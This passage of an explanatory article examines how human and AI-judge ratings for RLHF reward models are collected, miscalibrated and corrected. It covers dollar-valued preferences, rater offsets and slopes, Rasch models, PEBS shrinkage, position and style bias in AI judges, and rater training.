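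This is a problem only if no single model can give the better answer to both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training does involve such trade-offs. They tracked 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Overall loss fell, but the model ended up doing worse on 27% of the examples than it had at the start.

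One objection to the theorem is that it treats choices as error-free. Real people make more mistakes when two answers are close, so how often they choose one over the other carries some information about the size of the gap, and the Bradley-Terry model uses this information. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequency measures how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without a glaring spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, but this is a weaker point because a reward model can pool similar pairs.

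### Putting a price on the difference

To escape the theorem, a developer needs to know the size of each improvement but not the absolute quality of any answer. Whitfill and Slocum therefore kept the pair and asked people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If $w_i$ is the sum for moving from answer $y_i$ to answer $y_i'$, the reward model minimizes

$$\sum_i \bigl(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\bigr)^2$$

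When raters state in dollars how much they prefer one option to another, each rater's offset cancels, as it does in a comparison, but the size of the preference is kept. The slider that Wilde and colleagues used for robot paths in 2021 was a forerunner. Money adds a unit, since five dollars is five times one dollar, whereas nobody knows how many "slightly better"s make a "much better".

Five labelers priced more than 25,000 pairs of answers. They reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing between the answers. Whitfill and Slocum then compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses the prices.

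| Test | Comparisons | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the model that the labeler preferred | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favored the preferred answer, new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the sums | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the most direct test of the theorem. Labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model was better overall. The two methods picked different models in 48 of 401 trials. In those trials, the sums picked a model that the labeler liked at least as well as the other 44 times, and comparisons did so 16 times (both count as right when the labeler was indifferent). But the labelers who chose between the models had also assigned a value to each of the three differences, so the test partly measures whether people's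 overall judgments agree with their judgments of the individual differences. It also appears to use one person's judgments at a time, so it would not capture differences between people.

The remaining rows come from training a 7-billion-parameter model on the real data. The sums barely changed how often the model favored the preferred answer, but they shifted its successes toward the pairs people cared about and away from matters of style, as the theory predicts. On Arena-Hard, which measures wins against a GPT-4 model, its win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. That is a relative gain of about 55%, but the model was still weak, and the paper gives no margin of error.

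The effect was larger in a simulation that used exact scores from an existing reward model in place of people's ratings. Training on the size of the gap between two answers' scores produced answers that scored 50% higher on that reward model than training only on which answer won. Christiano and colleagues found the reverse with simulated robots. One plausible reason is that Whitfill and Slocum fitted gaps between two answers to the same prompt, while Christiano and colleagues fitted raw totals that varied widely in size.

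The sums were hypothetical, since nobody had to pay them. If everyone overstated every sum by the same factor, the result would not change, because only relative sizes matter, but it would be distorted if people overstated the sums for some kinds of improvement more than others.

Asking for money removes differences in offset between labelers but leaves differences in scale, which are the more serious problem. A dollar means less to a rich labeler than to a poor one, so the rich labeler's sums will be larger for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's sums by that labeler's standard deviation, on the grounds that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves preferences unchanged. But that holds only when the same constant is applied to all rewards. Dividing each person's sums by a different constant erases real differences in how much people care, just as standardizing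 ratings does. The differences in scale also have to be estimated from only five people.

### Current practice and AI judges

Most developers still train on comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of an RLHF course that mentions events of 2026, Lambert states that almost everyone reduces the data to a chosen and a rejected answer and keeps ratings "on the side". Annotators often record the strength of a preference, as they did on the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude, but this reduction discards it. Lambert also calls collecting such data the most opaque part of modern training after the initial stage, so published recipes may not reflect what the largest companies do.

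Several recent recipes replace the traditional reward model with an AI judge, a language model that reasons in writing about the answers before giving a verdict. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses both ratings and comparisons. The judge reads two answers, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then gives a ranking score from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge on every pair of answers the model generates for a prompt. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues also combine scores with a forced ranking, in an experimental model that they did not release.

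The training recipe in Shopee's *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) uses only comparisons. When a reference answer is available, the model gets a reward of 1 if its answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. The reference provides a fixed standard, which comparisons normally lack, but an answer that barely matches it gets the same reward as one that is far better.

AI judges have some of the same faults as human raters. In *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of financial research writing, two judges' scores correlated at about 0.94, but one judge was consistently more lenient. This offset would cause problems if a developer changed judges partway through and pooled the scores. *AffectOmni* (2026) reports that when judges see one answer at a time, their standards drift and their scores bunch together. It instead shows the judge all the candidate answers together and asks for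 scores from 1 to 10 relative to one another.

AI judges are easier to sway with style when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately, at least in the models that Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested. They had another model rewrite the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, and told it to leave the facts unchanged. The rewrite reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored the answers separately. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, separate scores tied at least 84% of the time, while comparisons ended in a tie less than 8% of the time. Judges comparing such answers may have only small, irrelevant differences to decide on.

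Tripathi and colleagues tested whether separate scores look robust only because they are insensitive. They made some answers break formatting instructions while sounding assertive. Separate scores stayed accurate, but comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the answer broke only one or two of its three instructions. The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are now old. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models released up to April 2026, and found very little bias toward longer answers under one comparison rubric. But two judges in commercial use strongly favored answers in a particular position, even though they gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again. A judge that scores one answer at a time can't have this position bias. NVIDIA counters the bias in comparisons by training its judge on each pair in both orders.

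Other researchers still favor comparisons. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites work in which comparisons were more stable than scores and closer to human judgment, although it also notes that AI judges often produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) helps explain the advantage. When AI judges assessed academic papers, comparisons matched human scores better than separate ratings did. The ratings ranked the papers just as well but fell in the wrong places on the scale, and recalibrating them removed the advantage.

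## Can miscalibrated ratings be corrected?

The simplest correction is to standardize each rater's scores, which raised agreement among the students who rated translations for Kreutzer and colleagues. But standardization assumes that every rater saw equally good outputs. Suppose two people use the scale in the same way, and one receives answers of quality 7, 8 and 9 while the other receives answers of quality 2, 3 and 4. Standardization makes their scores identical, so the answer of quality 4 gets the same score as the answer of quality 9, even though the raw scores were correct.

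Assigning outputs at random prevents this only if each person rates enough of them. Suppose the quality of outputs has a standard deviation of 2 points, and raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 1. The average quality of three random outputs then has a standard deviation of about 1.15, so subtracting a rater's mean adds more error than the offset it removes. With 20 outputs per rater, that standard deviation falls to 0.45, and subtracting the mean is worthwhile. Dividing by the standard deviation of a rater's scores is riskier still. When it is estimated from three normally distributed scores, the 95% range is 0.16 to 1.9 times the true value.

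The organizers of ICML 2012, a machine learning conference, tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful," according to a report by program chair John Langford that Wang and Shah quote. By Langford's account, the papers each reviewer received varied in quality much more than reviewers varied in their scoring habits, and each reviewer had too few papers to separate the two.

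Standardization is much safer when the same people rate everything. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion in videos, standardizes each annotator's ratings within a fixed panel that rated the same videos, so differences between annotators' averages can't come from having seen different videos.

### Separating strict raters from bad outputs

A better method estimates the quality of the outputs and the raters' offsets and slopes together, but it needs data that connect the raters. If one group rates only medical answers and another rates only recipes, the data can't show whether low medical scores come from strict raters or bad answers. Having raters score some of the same items makes it possible to separate the two explanations. This overlap can be indirect. If Dana and Eli rate some of the same answers, and Eli and Fay both rate others, Dana and Fay can be compared through Eli. Without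 shared items, a developer needs to assign items to raters at random and collect enough ratings per person for chance differences in item quality to average out.

The fit also needs a fixed reference scale. Doubling every output's quality and halving every rater's slope leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Adding 1 to every quality and subtracting each rater's slope from that rater's offset also leaves them unchanged. Analysts therefore have to set the zero and the unit by convention, for example by giving the average rater an offset of 0 and a slope of 1. Any such convention works within one fit, but scores from two fits aren't comparable unless their scales are linked.

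That caveat affects an attempt to correct the ratings from OpenAI's early work on summarization. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used the many-facet Rasch model, a common tool in educational testing. It models the odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ grade $k$ instead of the grade below, on criterion $i$:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

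Here $\theta_n$ is the output's quality, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity. The thresholds $\tau_{jk}$ differ between raters, so the model can also describe a rater who avoids the ends of the scale.

Fifteen trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four criteria. Among the models, one trained without human feedback had the highest raw average. After the correction, two RLHF models ranked highest, above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models' raw scores were too high because lenient raters had judged them.

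There are reasons to doubt this. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they handled, so differences in their leniency should largely have canceled out when the sources were compared. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint one, and they don't explain how they put the separate fits on one scale. The new ranking could be an artifact of that step. They call the work a proof of concept, and they evaluated finished models but did not train a reward model on the corrected scores.

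### A line for each rater

Raters in the PRISM dataset wrote their own conversations, so they almost never rated the same answer. Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), therefore uses a reward model's score as a proxy for an answer's quality. Raj trained one reward model on everybody's preferences. Then, for each of 1,394 people, Raj fitted a straight line from the model's scores to that person's ratings, which gave the person's slope and offset.

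Some people had given only six ratings, too few for a reliable line. PEBS therefore pulls each person's slope toward the group's:

$$\hat\alpha_j = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{group}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

$V_j$ is the sampling variance of the person's fitted slope, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of true slopes between people. Raj estimates $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of all the fitted slopes. If $\tau^2$ is 4 and $V_j$ is 12, the weight is 0.25, so a person with a fitted slope of 3 in a group with a slope of 1 gets a slope of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. If the same person gave four times as many similar ratings, $V_j$ would fall to 3, the weight would rise to 0.57, and the slope would be about 2.1. PEBS shrinks the offsets in the same way.

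Raj tested the lines on ratings left out of the fit. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 25.52 points out of 100 with one line for everyone, 23.73 with a separate line for each person, and 23.33 with shrinkage (PEBS). Most of the 8.6% improvement came from treating people separately, but even with shrinkage most of the error remained. Shrinkage matters more when data are scarce. PEBS is more accurate than the single line once it has five ratings per person, while separate lines need about 20 to match the single line. With around three ratings per person, PEBS is less accurate than the single line.

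Correcting offsets alone gives a 7.5% improvement, and correcting slopes alone gives 0.7%. The offset gain appears even when Raj scrambles the reward model's scores, so most of the benefit comes from knowing what score a person usually gives. A high average may reflect leniency, but it could also mean that the chatbots happened to answer that person's questions well. The reward model's scores are supposed to account for such differences, and where they don't, the fit counts good answers as leniency.

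The improvement is also uneven. Error rose for 28% of people, and shrinkage works worst for someone who has an unusual scale and few ratings, because it pulls the estimate of their scale toward rating habits they don't share. Raj warns that this could disproportionately affect underrepresented groups.

PEBS failed badly on some base models. Raj tested it on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, and treated the dataset's five scoring attributes as five raters. With reward models trained on coherence scores, PEBS cut the error by 42% on Phi-3 but increased it by 171% on Llama-3-8B and by 110% on Yi-1.5-34B. In both failures the reward model's predictions had bunched together, leaving little variation for estimating a slope. Attributes aren't people, and PEBS reduced error with all three reward models that Raj tried on human raters in PRISM and PluriHarms, but a reward model with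 bunched scores is still a poor reference scale.

### Does the correction improve training?

Predicting ratings more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a better AI system. A reward model mainly needs to rank answers correctly, and a rising line can't change the order of one person's answers. The reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 68.34% of pairs, both with one line for everyone and with PEBS.

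Raj reports a 5.7% improvement in the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends on both the size and the sign of the difference between two scores. A minority of people account for the gain, and the loss barely changes for the typical pair. Raj describes this minority as having unusual offsets, but a person's offset cancels when one of their scores is subtracted from another, so only the slopes can have changed the loss.

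The experiment also can't show whether correcting ratings before training would produce a better reward model or chatbot. Raj's reward model learned from comparisons, which contain no offsets to correct, and PEBS adjusted its scores after training.

Raj gives one sentence to an experiment with reinforcement learning. When a Qwen model trained on an uncorrected reward, it collapsed after drifting a certain distance from its starting point, while a model trained on the PEBS-corrected reward held up and scored 2.16 points higher with a judge. This could be a side effect of changing the reward's size. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drift, $\lambda K$, and for one rater the correction replaces the reward $r$ with $\alpha r + \beta$:

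$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha r + \beta] - \lambda K = \alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}K\Bigr) + \beta$$

The offset doesn't affect what the system learns, and a slope of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) derive the same relation and simulate it with factors from 1/16 to 64. When they enlarged the reward, the system kept gaining reward, but after about 70 steps it was getting worse on the original objective, which applies the full penalty for drift. When they shrank the reward, this decline didn't happen, but the system settled at a lower reward.

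If Raj compared the two systems at equal drift, as the wording suggests, that would partly answer the objection, because with perfect optimization, rescaling the reward doesn't change the best system available at a given amount of drift. But real training is imperfect, and larger rewards can make it unstable. The obvious control would be to multiply the uncorrected reward by a constant so that its spread matches the corrected one's, but Raj reports no such run.

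In a second training experiment, Raj relabeled preference pairs using the corrected scores and trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for a Llama model in a single run. But the uncorrected scores would have given the same winner in each person's pairs, again because a rising line preserves order. The gain may come from replacing noisy human choices with a reward model's more consistent ones. Raj doesn't report a run with labels from the uncorrected scores, which would test this.

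### When the scales are arbitrary

Wang and Shah allow each person's ratings to follow any rising curve instead of a straight line, and ask what a developer can still learn even if an adversary chose the curves. In their basic case, two reviewers each score a different item, assigned at random, and the task is to pick the better item.

They prove that no deterministic rule beats a coin flip in every such case. Picking the higher-scored item fails when one reviewer's lowest score is above the other's highest, because the rule then always picks the lenient reviewer's item, which is the better one half the time. Any other deterministic rule must pick the lower-scored item for some pair of scores, so it does no better than a coin flip when both reviewers use the same scale and give the two items those scores. Comparing means or medians can't guarantee a result better than chance either, however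 many people score each item.

A randomized rule can. It picks the higher-scored item with probability

$$\frac{1+w(d)}{2}, \qquad w(x)=\frac{x}{1+x}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the scores. (Any strictly increasing $w$ that stays between 0 and 1 will do.) For scores of 7 and 4, $w(3)$ is 0.75, so the rule picks the item with the 7 with probability 0.875.

Those are the scores from the earlier example, in which the lenient rater gave P a 7 and the strict rater gave the better output, Q, a 4. The rule picks Q only 12.5% of the time in that case. If the raters had swapped outputs, P would have received a 3 and Q an 8, and the rule would have picked Q about 91.7% of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, the rule is right 52.1% of the time. It beats a coin flip because the gap between the scores is wider when the lenient rater scores the better output, so the rule is more likely to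 pick the higher-scored output when that output is better.

The gain of two percentage points is small, and the rule is less accurate than picking the higher score when raters are well calibrated. In Wang and Shah's simulation, it was wrong about 38% of the time with perfectly calibrated reviewers, for whom picking the higher score is always right. With one biased reviewer, it was wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for picking the higher score. The theorem is more useful for countering the common belief that ratings on unknown scales contain no information beyond their order. Wang and Shah also show that, for ranking many items, a method that uses the scores beats every method that uses only their order, if all true rankings are equally likely.

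Wang and Shah had peer review and careful laboratory tests in mind, however, and they exclude quick crowd work. People who spend very little time on each question may give scores that contradict their own ranking of the same items, so their scores don't always rise with the quality they perceive. A lot of RLHF annotation is closer to this kind of crowd work.

### Faults that no rescaling repairs

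Rescaling can't recover distinctions that a rater never recorded. Most of the raters in the summarization data rarely used the low grades and often gave a 7, and no formula can determine which of two summaries was better if both got a 7. Rescaling also can't remove the random error from a single rating or supply an opinion for a rater who had none.

Differences in standards are easy to mistake for miscalibration. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to detailed responses, but a rater prefers brief ones. As the reward model's scores rise, the rater's scores will rise only slightly or fall. PEBS will then fit a low slope and treat a disagreement about quality as a habit of bunching scores together.

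A fixed offset also can't correct for a rater whose strictness changes. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that rater models typically assume a rater is equally severe on every subject and ignore the order of the ratings. Such models don't fit someone who is strict only about medical answers or someone who gets stricter as the day goes on. Analysts can add these effects to a model, but then they have to estimate more parameters from the same ratings.

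### Changing the rating task

Developers can also try to collect better ratings in the first place, for example by keeping earlier examples in view, which ought to limit drift. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people scored a simulated robot's attempts to press a button while the screen showed four attempts they had already scored. Two were closest to the new attempt in the reward model's predicted score, and two had the most similar movements. People could revise the old scores or skip an attempt that was hard to judge.

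About 300 scores were enough to train the robot well, but the human test involved only two people (the text later mentions four). Nobody did the task without the examples, so the result doesn't show that the examples made scoring more consistent. Choosing examples by predicted score could even nudge people toward the reward model's existing mistakes. Liu and colleagues also convert the scores into comparisons and treat those with larger score gaps as more certain, much as Wang and Shah's rule does. In simulations with moderate scoring noise, this worked better than treating every comparison as equally certain.

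Written anchors describe what each score means. OpenAI's summarization raters had them for at least grades 1, 4 and 7. For coherence, a 4 meant mistakes or confusing phrasing that made the summary a bit hard to understand. Yet Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found weighted kappas of only 0.31 to 0.50 between raters. The heavy use of 7s lowers kappa, though, and two raters gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time. No comparison group rated without anchors, so nobody can tell how much the anchors helped.

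*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) reports a test in which language models, rather than people, placed political actors on 21-point scales, first with only the two ends defined and then with full written definitions. With the full definitions, the models agreed more closely, and their scores moved by an average of 1.79 points. One model rated Israel's Likud party +4 for liberal democracy when it treated holding elections as sufficient, and −3 once the definition also covered how a party uses power. The definition changed what the model was judging, which rescaling its first answer could not have done. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the new scores are more accurate, since the models may just be following the same definition.

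Frame-of-reference training goes further than a written guide. As *Teaching raters to see* describes it, raters study examples of different levels of performance, make practice ratings, get feedback and discuss their reasoning. Recent annotation projects report better agreement after similar sessions. In *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), five people labeled emotions in the speech of Alzheimer's patients. Their kappa rose from 0.094 to 0.313 after a workshop, then fell to 0.231 in the next batch. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators classified psychological defenses in conversations. Their kappa rose from 0.496 to 0.667 over four rounds of practice and discussion, then was 0.639 in the full annotation.

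Both projects used categories instead of numbers, and neither had an untrained group for comparison. Some batches may have been easier than others, and the second project also rewrote its instructions between rounds.

An older controlled experiment had less encouraging results. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review, describes a 2014 study by Weitz and colleagues in which 21 physicians scored videos of medical students examining patients. Four days earlier, some of the physicians had attended a 90-minute workshop where they scored and discussed four recordings. The workshop had no detectable effect on how closely their scores matched an expert panel's. It made the trained physicians stricter, so a developer who trains only some raters could create a new difference in offsets.
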